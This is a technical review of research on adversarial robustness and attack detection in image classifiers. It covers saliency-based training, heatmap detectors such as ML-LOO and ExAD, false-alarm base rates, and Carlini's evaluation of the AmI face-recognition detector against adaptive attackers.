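The target I(x) is a heatmap from an adversarially trained network, made by adding random noise to the image 50 times, averaging the resulting gradient maps, and setting values close to the mean to zero. The researchers also trained networks on altered targets, including one with the pixels of each map shuffled at random, which keeps every value but destroys the arrangement.

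These are the results on CIFAR-10 against PGD with 40 steps and an ℓ∞ budget:

| Training | Accuracy with no attack | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | At 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Penalty on the gradients of all logits, no target | 85.4% | 32.3% | 2.5% |
| Both terms, map from a standard network | 84.4% | 28.0% | 1.8% |
| Both terms, shuffled map from a robust network | 85.7% | 29.2% | 1.9% |
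| Both terms, map from a robust network | 85.7% | 46.6% | 14.3% |
| Adversarial (ℓ2 budget of 80/255) | 90.3% | 59.4% | 25.4% |

At 4/255, training with a meaningless target heatmap already gives 29% robust accuracy, presumably because the size term still works. The correct arrangement adds 17 points, but only if it comes from a robust network. Maps from a standard network did no better than shuffled ones.

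The new network may therefore simply be copying the robust one through its gradients. Noack and colleagues argue that it does more than that, because the averaged maps worked better than plain gradients from the same robust network, which gave only 39.9% at 4/255. On MNIST, the new network even beat the network that supplied its targets, by 41% to 32% under an ℓ∞ attack at 0.25. However, the network that supplied the targets had been trained against ℓ2 attacks, so the comparison did not favour it. Noack and colleagues don't offer the method as a practical defence, because it requires adversarial training first.

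Noack and colleagues also shuffled between 10% and 100% of the pixels in the MNIST targets. As they shuffled more, robust accuracy fell even though the gradient shrank, so the length of one logit's gradient can't fully explain robustness. A network can also shorten that gradient by moving all its logits closer together, which makes it no harder to fool, and they did not report the gaps between logits. They tested only with PGD, not with AutoAttack or any gradient-free attack, so their robust accuracy figures are probably too high.

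Targets drawn by people have helped less. *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) used boxes around the objects in Tiny ImageNet and outlines of the flowers in the Flower-17 dataset, and reported gains of 2–4% in robustness. When the method was added to existing adversarial training, the gain was 1–3 points under the stronger attacks. Here too, maps from an adversarially trained network were especially effective.

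### Aligning gradients with features at every layer

Lin, Yeap and Kiringa (2025), in *DeepDefense*, use the model's own features as the target. At each chosen layer i, they take the features F_i and the gradient of the loss with respect to those features, and train with

$$L+\sum_i \beta_i\Big(1-\cos\big(F_i,\nabla_{F_i}L\big)\Big).$$

At the input, F is the image itself, so the term resembles the alignment between image and gradient that Etmann and colleagues measured. Lin and colleagues correctly reason that if the gradient points along the image, any change at right angles to the image leaves the loss the same to first order. But an attacker can change the image in other directions too, and for a gradient of a given length, the best ℓ2 attack does equal damage whatever the gradient's direction. The defence therefore depends on the model being insensitive to changes along the image, which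 mainly alter its contrast.

The experiments used small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and attacked only images that every network classified correctly. The table gives average accuracy over five training runs. APGD is the self-tuning version of PGD from AutoAttack, and its targeted form aims for particular wrong classes.

| Attack | Undefended | Adversarial training | Edge-focused variant | Feature alignment in three layers |
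|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8.3% | 24.6% | 62.4% | 74.6% |
| APGD | 0.1% | 42.5% | 33.8% | 57.8% |
| Targeted APGD | 0.0% | 28.0% | 15.4% | 19.4% |
| Square Attack | 8.1% | 27.9% | 45.1% | 57.3% |
| "AutoAttack" | 86.3% | 87.5% | 87.7% | 86.5% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that their method, feature alignment, outperforms adversarial training, and it does under most of the 15 attacks they ran. But when each method faces the attack that damages it most, feature alignment scores 19.4% (under targeted APGD) and adversarial training scores 21.6% (under a variant of FGSM). Feature alignment scores 74.6% under PGD, a weaker attack, which suggests that masked gradients made PGD less effective.

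The AutoAttack row can't be right if both attacks used the same budget. The undefended network scores 86.3% under AutoAttack but zero under targeted APGD alone, and AutoAttack includes targeted APGD, so it should be at least as damaging. Either AutoAttack's budget was far smaller or the attack did not run properly. The alignment also carried over poorly to new images. The average cosine in the first layer was about 0.94 on the training set and 0.54 on the test set.

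### Heatmap targets combined with adversarial training

Adversarial training already shapes heatmaps, and a designer can control the shape by changing the attacker used in training. Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, replace the fixed budget with a cost h(δ) that the attacker pays for each perturbation. If the loss is nearly linear, the attacker's best net gain is

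$$\max_\delta\big\{\delta\cdot g-h(\delta)\big\}=h^*(g),$$

where h\* is called the Fenchel conjugate of h. Training against this attacker is then approximately the same as adding h\*(g) to the loss. For example, let changing a pixel by δ cost δ²/(4εw²). The attacker does best with δ = 2εw²g and gains εw²g², so the model pays a squared gradient penalty with weight w² at that pixel. A large w makes a pixel cheap to attack and pushes its gradient down. Giving large weights to the background therefore concentrates the heatmap on the object.

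Gong and colleagues used adversarial training to match a bird classifier's heatmaps to records of where experts had looked. The overlap between the top 5% of pixels in the two maps rose from 33% to 51%, while accuracy fell from 67.6% to 65.0%. Their main robustness tests measured how much attacks on the heatmap changed it, not whether the predicted label changed. They therefore show that adversarial training can produce a chosen heatmap, but not that this makes the label harder for an attack to change.

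Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, tested a map target together with adversarial training, and their results show what the target adds. Their loss has four parts:

$$L_{\text{class}}+0.5\,L_{\text{adv}}+L_{\text{map}}+L_{\text{mix}} .$$

The loss L_adv trains the model to keep both its predictions and its Grad-CAM heatmap stable under PGD attack. L_map trains the heatmap to resemble a greyscale copy of the image, which is easy to make. L_mix applies similar constraints to blends of two training images and also encourages compact heatmaps. The greyscale copy is a crude target because it highlights whatever is bright, so for a black dog in the snow it would highlight the snow.

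Chen and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on eight image datasets, four of everyday objects and four from wildlife cameras, and attacked them with ten steps of PGD at ε = 0.02, about 5/255. Average robust accuracy was 13.1% with standard training and 56.5% with the full method. Adversarial training accounts for the gain. Without L_adv, robust accuracy on one wildlife dataset dropped from 42.4% to 4.4%. The map target slightly reduces the gain, since removing L_map raised the average to 58.1% and matched or improved the result on six of the eight datasets.

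Chen and colleagues acknowledge that removing the map target may increase robust accuracy, and recommend leaving it out when nobody needs explanations. They keep it for the quality of the heatmaps, but it improved their measure of how much the model relies on the highlighted region in only four of the eight collections. Grad-CAM may also be too coarse to protect a model. For an ordinary 224 × 224 photograph, a ResNet-50 gives a map of 7 × 7 cells before stretching. The 150,528 derivatives that an attacker uses can still vary widely when only those 49 values are trained.

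Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability-Guided Defense*, use LIME to decide which features the model should ignore. They flag a feature if LIME gives it a high score that a reference ResNet-50 doesn't support, if its gradient is large, or if its LIME score varies a lot between slightly altered copies of the image. They then blank out the flagged features, penalise the model's squared gradient there, and add FGSM examples to the training data:

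$$L+\alpha\,L_{\text{FGSM}}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S}\Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\Big)^2 .$$

S is the set of flagged features, recomputed after each round of training. With a ResNet-18 and PGD at ε = 0.01, robust accuracy rose from 44.1% to 71.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 23.1% to 42.0% on CIFAR-100. That ε is about a third of the usual value for these datasets, and the experiments used only two adversarial attacks, FGSM and PGD. The experiments compared the refined network only with the original network, not with one given FGSM training alone, so the contribution of LIME is unknown.

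Wang and colleagues also derive a minimum distance that an attacker must move the input, but their formula sets the derivative to zero at every flagged pixel. They justify this by assuming training has made each of those derivatives small. But many small derivatives add up under an ℓ∞ attack, so the true distance can be much shorter than the formula gives.

### Conflicting results on saliency-guided training

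Saliency-guided training has no outside target. At each step, the software finds the pixels with the lowest gradients, replaces them with random values to make a masked image x̃, and trains the model to give the same answer as before:

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(\tilde x)\,\|\,f(x)\big).$$

D_KL measures how far apart the two sets of class probabilities are. The method makes heatmaps cleaner by training the model to ignore pixels that already mattered little.

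Karkehabadi (2023), in *Does Saliency-Based Training Bring Robustness for Deep Neural Networks in Image Classification?*, found that models trained this way remained vulnerable despite their clear heatmaps. Guesmi, Aswani and Shafique (2024), in *Exploring the Interplay of Interpretability and Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, came to the opposite conclusion. On MNIST, saliency-guided training raised accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.25 from 27.9% to 51.8%. On CIFAR-10, it gained more than 20 points under FGSM at ε = 0.025. They also combined it with adversarial training by masking attacked images, and compared the methods on MNIST under PGD at ε = 0.2:

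| Training | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard | 16.4% |
| Adversarial, with FGSM | 8.3% |
| Saliency-guided | 49.1% |
| Saliency-guided and adversarial | 55.7% |

The choice of baseline makes these gains look better than they are. Adversarial training that scores below an undefended model has failed, perhaps through catastrophic overfitting. Mądry and colleagues reached 89% on MNIST by training with PGD, even with a larger perturbation budget of 0.3. Guesmi and colleagues tested with FGSM, PGD and a version of FGSM with momentum, all of which rely on gradients, so their tests can't rule out gradient masking.

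The two conclusions also answer different questions: whether the training is better than no defence (Guesmi and colleagues) and whether a model with clear heatmaps is safe (Karkehabadi). A network that still misclassifies half the digits under attack can be better than an undefended one and still be vulnerable.

Saliency-guided training can make a heatmap cleaner while leaving most of the model's sensitivity in place, as the linear score 3·x₁ + 1·x₂ shows. The training would replace x₂, the feature with the smaller gradient, with random values and push its weight towards zero. If that weight reached zero, the heatmap would have a single bright spot at x₁. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 could still shift the score by up to 0.3, down from 0.4, because the training leaves the larger weight, on x₁, unchanged.

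## Detection experiments with known attacks

A detector examines each incoming input without changing the classifier. Heatmap detectors are based on the hypothesis that an attack changes which input features the classifier relies on, as well as its prediction. If a perturbation makes a classifier label a car "cat", the heatmap for "cat" should differ from the heatmaps of real cats.

When an attack makes a model classify a car as a cat, the detector should compare the image's heatmap with those of real cats, because it never gets the unaltered picture of the car. *ExAD* (Vardhan, Liu and colleagues, 2021) made this point against earlier work that compared the heatmap of an attacked image with that of its original.

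Most experiments follow the same steps. Researchers take images that the classifier gets right, attack the classifier and keep the attacks that succeed. They compute heatmaps for the clean and attacked images, then either set a threshold on one statistic of the map or train a second model to tell the two apart. They then measure the detection rate, the share of adversarial examples that the detector flags, on new images. The attacks target only the classifier, so the results don't apply to an attacker who also tries to fool the detector. Most of these experiments date from 2018 to 2021 and used small classifiers and attacks older than AutoAttack, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

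Some early evidence went against the hypothesis. *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks* (2019) reported that existing methods produced similar maps for an image and its attacked versions. One of them, guided backpropagation, is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network. In a skiing picture, it highlighted the ski, the people and the mountain regardless of the predicted class. But a detector can pick up differences that people miss, and Vardhan and colleagues later used guided backpropagation in a successful detector.

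### ML-LOO and the spread of leave-one-out scores

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, used leave-one-out at its finest scale, blanking one pixel value at a time and measuring the fall in the probability of the predicted class c:

$$\phi_i(x)=f_c(x)-f_c(x_{(i)}).$$

Here x₍ᵢ₎ is the image with value i set to zero. For a CIFAR-10 image, one map takes 3,072 extra runs of the classifier. The interquartile range summarizes the map in a single number. It is the width of the interval that holds the middle half of the scores. If a quarter of the scores are below −0.001 and a quarter are above 0.002, the interquartile range is 0.003.

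Yang and colleagues first tested the method on CIFAR-10 with the Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack, which looks for the smallest change to an image that gives it a wrong label. The scores of attacked images were usually more spread out than those of clean images. Measuring the spread by standard deviation gave the same pattern but separated the two groups slightly less well. They suggest that attacks push images into regions where the classifier's decisions are unstable.

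Low confidence could explain part of the difference. With two classes, a small change Δs in the gap between the logits changes the probability p by about p(1 − p)Δs. If blanking a pixel changes the gap by 0.1, the probability changes by about 0.025 when p is 0.5, but by only 0.00001 when p is 0.9999. An attack that stops as soon as the label flips tends to leave the classifier unsure, which increases all the scores even if their pattern stays the same. The experiments didn't include a threshold on confidence alone, which would have been a useful comparison and required much less computation.

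The interquartile range also failed when attacks had varied confidence levels. An attacker can raise the C&W attack's confidence setting, which requires the wrong class's logit to lead the true one by a chosen margin. The solution in ML-LOO (the "ML" stands for multi-layer) was to look inside the network. For a neuron n in a hidden layer, the score becomes

$$\phi_i^{(n)}(x)=f_n(x)-f_n(x_{(i)}),$$

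where f_n is the neuron's activation. The idea is that the attacked image's internal representation drifts away from the original's gradually, layer by layer. The middle layers may therefore still show uncertainty when the output doesn't. The method needs no additional runs, because each run already computes every activation. A logistic regression, trained on clean and attacked images, combines the interquartile ranges of the different neurons into one verdict.

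In *Adversarial example detection based on saliency map features*, Wang and Gong (2021) also found that the saliency maps of clean and attacked images differ more in deeper hidden layers, and they built a detector that uses maps from several layers.

Yang and colleagues tested ML-LOO on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. For each of six attacks, they made 2,000 attacked images, using 1,000 of them to train the detector and 1,000 to test it, each time with the matching originals. Besides C&W, FGSM and PGD, the attacks were DeepFool, which also looks for a minimal change, the Boundary Attack, which needs only the predicted labels, and JSMA, which changes as few pixels as possible. These are the results for C&W, with two kinds of classifier on the colour images:

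| Images and classifier | AUC | Detection rate at 1% false alarms | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 1.000 | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.995 | 86% | 98% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 0.977 | 33% | 84% | 98% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 0.967 | 33% | 70% | 92% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 0.958 | 7% | 66% | 88% |

The AUC hardly drops from the top row to the bottom, but the detection rate at 1% false alarms falls from 98% to 7%. The AUC averages over all thresholds, including many that would flag half of all harmless inputs, so a detector with a higher AUC can catch fewer attacks at a low false alarm rate. On CIFAR-10 with the DenseNet, ML-LOO had an AUC of 0.977. Another detector, which measures how far an image's hidden features lie from those typical of its class, had an AUC of 0.966. Yet at 1% false alarms, ML-LOO caught 33% of the attacks and the other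 detector caught 48%.

MNIST is a weak test of detectors. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review that includes its own comparison of detectors, found that most of them easily caught attacks on MNIST but not on other datasets. It observes that saliency maps highlight only the digit in MNIST images, but also highlight the texture around the object in CIFAR images.

ML-LOO also depends on the attacks it was trained on. Yang and colleagues trained one version on C&W attacks alone and tested it on other attacks against the CIFAR-10 ResNet. At 5% false alarms, it compares as follows with versions trained on the attack in question:

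| Attack in the test | Detector trained on the same attack | Detector trained on C&W |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 96% | 96% |
| Boundary Attack | 99% | 97% |
| JSMA | 82% | 91% |
| FGSM | 99% | 14% |

The paper describes the detector as able to catch unknown attacks, but it caught 14% of the FGSM examples, not much more than the 5% that flagging inputs at random would catch. It caught 48% of the PGD examples. C&W, DeepFool and the Boundary Attack all search for a small change that barely crosses into another class, while FGSM and PGD can use the whole perturbation budget, so the detector may have learned to recognize minimal changes.

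Training on C&W attacks of mixed confidence gave a similar result. At a 5% false alarm rate, ML-LOO caught 94% of high-confidence attacks but only 21% of low-confidence ones, and 42% of the mixture. The other detectors caught at most 17% of the mixture. In the first table, a detector trained on what appears to be the same low-confidence attack caught 98%. Using hidden layers helps when confidence varies, but the defender still needs to know roughly how the attacker works.

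### Detectors based on SHAP

Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, trained a detector on SHAP values instead of a single measure of spread. They computed these values for the neurons in the classifier's last hidden layer rather than for the input pixels, because those neurons respond to more abstract features. Their CIFAR-10 classifier has 64 neurons in that layer and ten classes, so each image gets a "signature" of 640 values, one for each pair of neuron and class.

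In one example, an attack made the classifier label an image of a car as "cat". The resulting signature kept two of the five rows of high values typical of cars and had part of a cluster typical of cats. In a two-dimensional plot of the signatures of many images, the clean images formed ten clusters, one per class, and the adversarial examples formed an eleventh.

The detector, a small neural network, had an AUC of 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on MNIST. It was also tested on unfamiliar attacks by repeatedly leaving one combination of attack method and distance measure out of training and testing on that combination. The AUC was almost unchanged on CIFAR-10, at 0.965, and slightly higher on MNIST, at 0.973. This is a better result than ML-LOO's on FGSM, but the test was easier, because a detector tested on PGD with an ℓ2 budget could have trained on PGD with an ℓ∞ budget and on many other attacks.

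It's also unclear how much the explanation contributes to detection. The 640 SHAP values are computed from the 64 activations and the classifier's fixed last layer, so they can't contain anything about the image that the activations lack. SHAP may make this information easier for a small detector to learn from. Training the same detector on the raw activations would test this, but Fidel and colleagues don't report doing so.

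Saito and Wang (2019), in *Explaining Away Attacks Against Neural Networks*, returned to pixel-level maps and used larger images. They attacked 10,000 ImageNet images with an iterated version of FGSM, then mapped the clean and attacked versions with a combination of SHAP and integrated gradients. They trained two standard classifiers on the maps and held out a fifth of the pairs for testing. Logistic regression distinguished clean from attacked images with about 99.1% accuracy, and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, did so with 99.8%.

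Low confidence can't fully explain these results. In Saito and Wang's example, the network assigned 99.00% confidence to "African elephant" before the attack and 99.21% to "ping-pong ball" after it. But attacked images had smaller map values than clean ones, the opposite of the change in ML-LOO. Saito and Wang interpret the smaller values as a lack of evidence for the network's wrong answer. Whether an attack makes the scores abnormally large or small thus seems to depend on the classifier, the attack and the kind of map, so a threshold chosen in one experiment could flag clean images instead of attacked ones in another.

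The 99.8% also comes from a narrow test. They used one family of attacks at one strength, in three variants that differ only in the choice of wrong label. They list other kinds of attack as future work.

### Map entropy

Some researchers hoped that one cheap statistic of the plain gradient would be enough. Yap, Xu and Prabhu, in *On Detecting Adversarial Inputs with Entropy of Saliency Maps*, proposed Shannon entropy, which is low when a few values dominate and high when the values vary widely:

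$$Q=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i .$$

Here p_i is the share of pixels in the map with value i. The method needs one backward pass, whereas ML-LOO needs thousands of classifier runs. On ImageNet, the average entropy of the maps was 15.27 bits for clean images, 15.46 for images from a targeted attack, and 15.50 and 15.51 for FGSM images at ε = 0.1 and 0.3.

These averages don't show whether the statistic can detect attacks, because Yap and colleagues report neither a detection rate nor how much the entropy varies between images. Suppose the entropy follows a bell curve in both groups, with the same standard deviation and averages 0.23 bits apart. The AUC would be over 0.99 if the standard deviation were 0.05 bits, but only 0.63, not much better than guessing, if it were 0.5 bits.

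The statistic also has little room to increase. A map of 224 × 224 pixels, the usual size for such networks, can have an entropy of at most log₂ 50,176, or 15.6 bits, and the clean images are already close to that. By the published definition, entropy doesn't depend on where the values lie in the map, so it can't directly measure the spread from the main object to wider regions that Yap and colleagues describe.

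### Reconstruction and ensembles

A detector can also learn what normal maps look like without any attacked images, as Ko and Lim's MNIST detector does by reconstructing gradient maps. Ko and Lim report an AUC of 0.958 against FGSM and 0.994 against both PGD and a version of the attack with momentum. They used the same ten reconstruction networks, each with a single hidden layer of 64 units, for every attack. Since training involved no attacks, these results are better evidence of generalisation than a test that leaves out one attack among many, though they all come from MNIST.

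Vardhan and colleagues extended the approach to an ensemble of explainers. They considered six methods but rejected the plain gradient, calling its performance on their validation images "unacceptable". The other five were gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and its variant pattern attribution. Each method has its own detector for each class, so a dataset with ten classes needs 50 detectors. When the classifier labels an image "shirt", each of the five shirt detectors checks the map from its own method, and the system flags the image if any detector classifies its map as abnormal.

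Vardhan and colleagues rejected the same kind of map that Ko and Lim used successfully, but the two systems had different requirements. Vardhan and colleagues set each reconstruction detector to flag at most 0.2% of clean validation images, because the false alarms of five detectors add up. A detector with an AUC of 0.958 can still miss most attacks at such a strict threshold. Their system also had to cover images of clothing and colour photographs, where gradient maps are less tidy than on digits.

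One version of the ensemble reconstructs normal maps, and another learns from both clean and attacked images. In tests with 100 attacked images for each of six attacks, both versions detected 98% to 100% of the attacked images on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with false alarm rates of 0.6% to 1.1%. These results are among the best for heatmap detectors. However, with only 100 images per attack, even a perfect score is compatible with a true detection rate of about 97%.

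Two of the six attacks also had a large perturbation budget, ε = 0.3, on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, this lets an attacker change every pixel value by up to 76 of the 255 brightness steps, almost ten times the usual 8. When trained on C&W attacks alone, the learning version still caught 87% to 100% of the other attacks on CIFAR-10. It transferred much better than ML-LOO, but the perturbations were larger.

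*Detection Defense Against Adversarial Attacks with Saliency Map* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2020) compared the classifier's predictions for an image and for a version made from the image's Grad-CAM map. This method generally detected over 80% of attacks.

### Detecting attacks without explaining the model

A heatmap detector that successfully detects attacks may be picking up the attacker's noise rather than a change in which parts of the image the classifier relies on. Heatmaps depend on the pixels, and some methods multiply by pixel values, so noise in the image can carry over into the map.

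Zhang, Yang and colleagues (*Detecting Adversarial Perturbations with Saliency*, 2018) trained a convolutional network to detect attacks from images stacked with their gradient maps. Such a network can learn patterns in the maps that a single statistic such as entropy does not capture. The trained network detected 91% to 98% of attacks on CIFAR-10, depending on the attack, with 2% to 9% false alarms. On ten ImageNet classes, it detected 84% to 94%, with 7% to 11% false alarms.

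A detector that Zhang and colleagues trained only on features from the network's first layer, without the gradient map, caught 99.0% of attacks. The first layer of an image network mostly responds to edges and fine texture, long before the network assigns a class. The researchers added the gradient map because an attacker could easily fool the first-layer detector and the classifier together.

Their detector's accuracy also depended on the size of the perturbation. Against FGSM on CIFAR-10, a detector trained on the largest perturbations was only 58% accurate on the smallest, where guessing would give 50%. One trained on the smallest was 91% accurate on the largest. This could mean that the detector learned to recognise strong noise, or that changes in the heatmap are harder to detect when the attack is weak.

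Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FeatureLens*, provide a more direct control, since their detector has no access to the classifier at all. It computes 51 statistics of the image:

- Nine describe how the image's energy is divided between coarse and fine detail.
- Thirty-nine describe changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels. These are also called gradients, but they are properties of the picture and not derivatives of a model.
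- Two describe edges and texture.
- One measures how far the image is from a reference set of normal images.

A small standard classifier then decides whether the image is adversarial. For each attack, the dataset had 3,000 clean and 3,000 attacked images. The best version, based on decision trees, had these accuracies when the training and test attacks were the same:

| Attack | Accuracy of FeatureLens |
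|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.75% |
| PGD | 99.85% |
| C&W | 99.70% |
| DAmageNet, a ready-made set of adversarial images | 99.50% |

This equals the 99.8% that Saito and Wang got with explanations on ImageNet. The most useful statistics described the balance of coarse and fine detail, where faint pixel noise would show up. When the detector was tested on attacks it hadn't trained on, its average accuracy was between 92% and 98%, depending on the training attack. A competing detector that uses the classifier's internal activation patterns scored over 98% on attacks it had trained on but only about 85% on others.

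High accuracy with a heatmap therefore doesn't show that the explanation is what reveals the attack. The control doesn't prove the opposite either, because *FeatureLens* used different images and attacks from the heatmap studies. Its scores could also partly reflect traces of how the researchers processed and saved the attacked images. A fair test would run detectors based on image statistics, confidence, activations and heatmaps on the same images, and measure what the heatmap adds to the other three. It would also include images with random noise of the same size as the attacks. A detector of abnormal reasons should not flag these images if the classifier still labels them correctly, whereas a noise detector would.

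### False alarms when attacks are rare

In nearly all these experiments, about half of the test images were adversarial. In use, attacks would probably be much rarer, and the share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how rare. If π is the share of inputs that are adversarial, r the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are real}=\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)} .$$

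A detector that catches 95% of attacks and flags 5% of harmless inputs is 95% accurate on a balanced test set. But if only one input in 1,000 is an attack, fewer than 2% of the inputs it flags are attacks.

For 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are attacks, this detector and some of the published ones compare as follows:

| Detector and test | Attacks caught out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
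|---|---|---|---|
| Example above (95% detection, 5% false alarms) | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| ML-LOO, CIFAR-100 ResNet, C&W | 33 | 999 | 3.2% |
| ML-LOO, CIFAR-10 ResNet, C&W | 86 | 999 | 7.9% |
| ExAD with reconstruction, CIFAR-10, most attacks | 100 | 819 | 10.9% |

Even the best of these would raise about eight false alarms for every real one. This may be acceptable if each alarm only triggers a quick second check, but not if a person has to investigate each alarm or the system turns away the user. For half of the alarms to be real at this attack rate, a detector that catches 95% of attacks would have to flag fewer than one in 1,000 harmless inputs. The ML-LOO experiments had 1,000 clean test images for each attack, so a single flagged image would decide whether a detector met that target.

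False-alarm rates can also look lower than they would be in use when researchers leave out clean images that the classifier gets wrong. Vardhan and colleagues left these out, and their CIFAR-10 classifier got 15% of clean images wrong. If it mistakes an ordinary dog for a cat, the heatmap for "cat" may well look abnormal too. An alarm would be useful there, since the label is wrong, but it would not indicate an attack.

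## Detection when the attacker adapts

Attacked images may have unusual heatmaps only because the attacker did not try to make the heatmaps look normal. An adaptive attacker can search for an image that gets a wrong label and also passes the heatmap check, so detection rates measured only against non-adaptive attacks can be far too high.

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a cipher should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, apply the principle to classifiers by assuming that the attacker knows the classification and defence algorithms but not a secret key. Heatmap detectors usually have no key, so by this standard a fair test gives the attacker full knowledge of the detector. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) also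 advises practitioners to plan for adaptive attackers who know their defences.

### AmI, a detector for face recognition

The best-documented case is AmI, a detector for the face-recognition network VGG-Face that Tao, Ma and colleagues presented in *Attacks Meet Interpretability* (2018). People recognise a face by features such as the eyes, nose and mouth, which a small perturbation leaves almost unchanged. Tao and colleagues reasoned that a wrong answer must therefore come from neurons that don't correspond to such features. AmI examines neurons inside the network rather than a heatmap over the pixels, but it relies on the same hypothesis as heatmap detectors.

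To find the neurons for the nose, Tao and colleagues pasted other people's noses into a photograph and listed the neurons whose values changed by more than the median for their layer. They then pasted the original nose into other people's faces and listed the neurons whose values changed by no more than the median. A neuron on both lists is a "witness" for the nose. They repeated this for ten photographs and kept the neurons that were witnesses in a majority of them. Layers have between 64 and 4,096 neurons, but each facial feature had fewer than 20 witnesses in any layer.

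AmI then runs a second copy of the network that strengthens the witnesses and weakens other neurons with high values. The new value of a witness is

$$v'=\Big[1.15+1-e^{-(v-v_{\min})/(\beta\sigma)}\Big]\,v,$$

where v is the old value, v_min is the minimum and σ is the standard deviation of the witnesses' values in that layer. Tao and colleagues set β to 60. If the two copies name different people, AmI flags the photograph as adversarial.

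The tests of AmI covered seven kinds of attack, including visible patches, printed-on glasses and faint perturbations, with 100 attacked images for each attack and choice of target. AmI detected 94% of the attacked images on average, with a false-alarm rate of 9.91%. On 1,000 photographs from another collection, the false-alarm rate was 8.97%. Feature squeezing, another detector, compares the network's outputs for an image and simplified versions of it. It detected 55%, with a false-alarm rate of 23.3%.

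Most of AmI's reported success came from weakening neurons. Weakening alone caught 89% of attacks on average, with a false-alarm rate of 7.9%, while strengthening alone caught only 8% and 19% in the two patch tests. When Tao and colleagues left out the witnesses for one facial feature, detection hardly changed, but the false-alarm rate rose to between 18% and 27%.

Tao and colleagues did not test AmI against an attacker trying to evade it. One of the reviews published by NeurIPS (2018), which accepted their paper, praised the idea but questioned how easily it would extend to other tasks.

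### Carlini's test

*Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) concludes that it is not. Carlini's attacker knew VGG-Face but ignored AmI when making the images, and tried again whenever AmI rejected one. This succeeded every time, after a median of 25 tries. By this measure, AmI's detection rate was 0%, lower than the 9.9% rate at which it flags harmless photographs.

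The changes were also small. Tao and colleagues had not published a threat model, which states what the attacker may know and change, but they told Carlini privately that they intended an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, about a third of the usual size. The attack stayed within that budget.

The figures of 94% and 0% are compatible because they measure different things. If nearly every try fooled VGG-Face and every try had the same chance of getting past AmI, a median of 25 tries would mean that AmI stopped about 97% of individual images. But an attacker who can keep trying needs only one image to get through, so a 3% chance per try is enough.

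The attacker must find out whether the AmI detector accepts an image. Someone with a copy of the detector can check this privately, but a live system could lock out a user after a few rejections. Carlini expected an attack designed against AmI to be much more efficient, and warned researchers not to judge future defences only by attackers who ignore the defence.

### Two replications

Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, reran AmI with its original code and data. The default setting, β = 60, did not reproduce the published detection rates, but they could match each rate by choosing a different β:

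| Attack | Published rate | Rate at β = 60 | β that matches the published rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, first target | 97% | 19% | 8 |
| Patch, second target | 98% | 40% | 8 |
| Glasses, first target | 85% | 36% | 19 |
| Glasses, second target | 85% | 44% | 16.5 |
| FGSM | 91% | 66% | 12 |
| Repeated small FGSM steps | 90% | 61% | 14 |

They conclude that the high published rates came from tuning β, although Tao and colleagues give its value as 60. The weakening step may instead have worked differently in the replication. For patches, the rates of 19% and 40% are much closer to what Tao and colleagues reported for strengthening alone than to the 94% and 97% they reported for weakening alone. Either way, a defender can't choose β to suit an attack without knowing which attack is coming.

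A smaller β makes AmI strengthen the witnesses more. For a witness three standard deviations above the minimum, the formula multiplies its value by 1.20 when β is 60 and by 1.60 when β is 5. The second copy then differs more from the original network, so the two are more likely to give different labels to any photograph, attacked or not.

This trade-off appears in the larger experiment by Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*. They used Carlini's published code to make 6,705 attacked images and counted what happened at two settings of β:

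| Outcome | β = 60 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-Face is right, AmI accepts the image | 4,241 | 437 |
| VGG-Face is right, AmI flags the image | 10 | 4,948 |
| VGG-Face is fooled, AmI flags the image | 10 | 1,320 |
| VGG-Face is fooled, AmI accepts the image | 3 | 0 |
| Images counted | 4,264 | 6,705 |

At β = 5, AmI caught all 1,320 images that fooled VGG-Face, including the three it had missed at β = 60. But it also flagged 4,948 (92%) of the 5,385 attack images that had not fooled the network. A detector that flagged every image would also have caught all 1,320. Because the 5,385 images were failed attacks, 92% is not quite a false-alarm rate for ordinary photographs. But if AmI flags ordinary photographs at a similar rate, it would be unusable at this setting.

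Ma and colleagues object that Carlini tested AmI only on images that had fooled both copies of the network in the same way, and so counted only its failures. They add that AmI catches such images when β is 5. The objection is fair if readers take the 0% as a detection rate for single images, but Carlini claimed that an attacker who keeps trying will get through. The images used to test AmI at β = 5 had also been made to pass at β = 60, and a fair test would let the attacker search for images that pass at β = 5.

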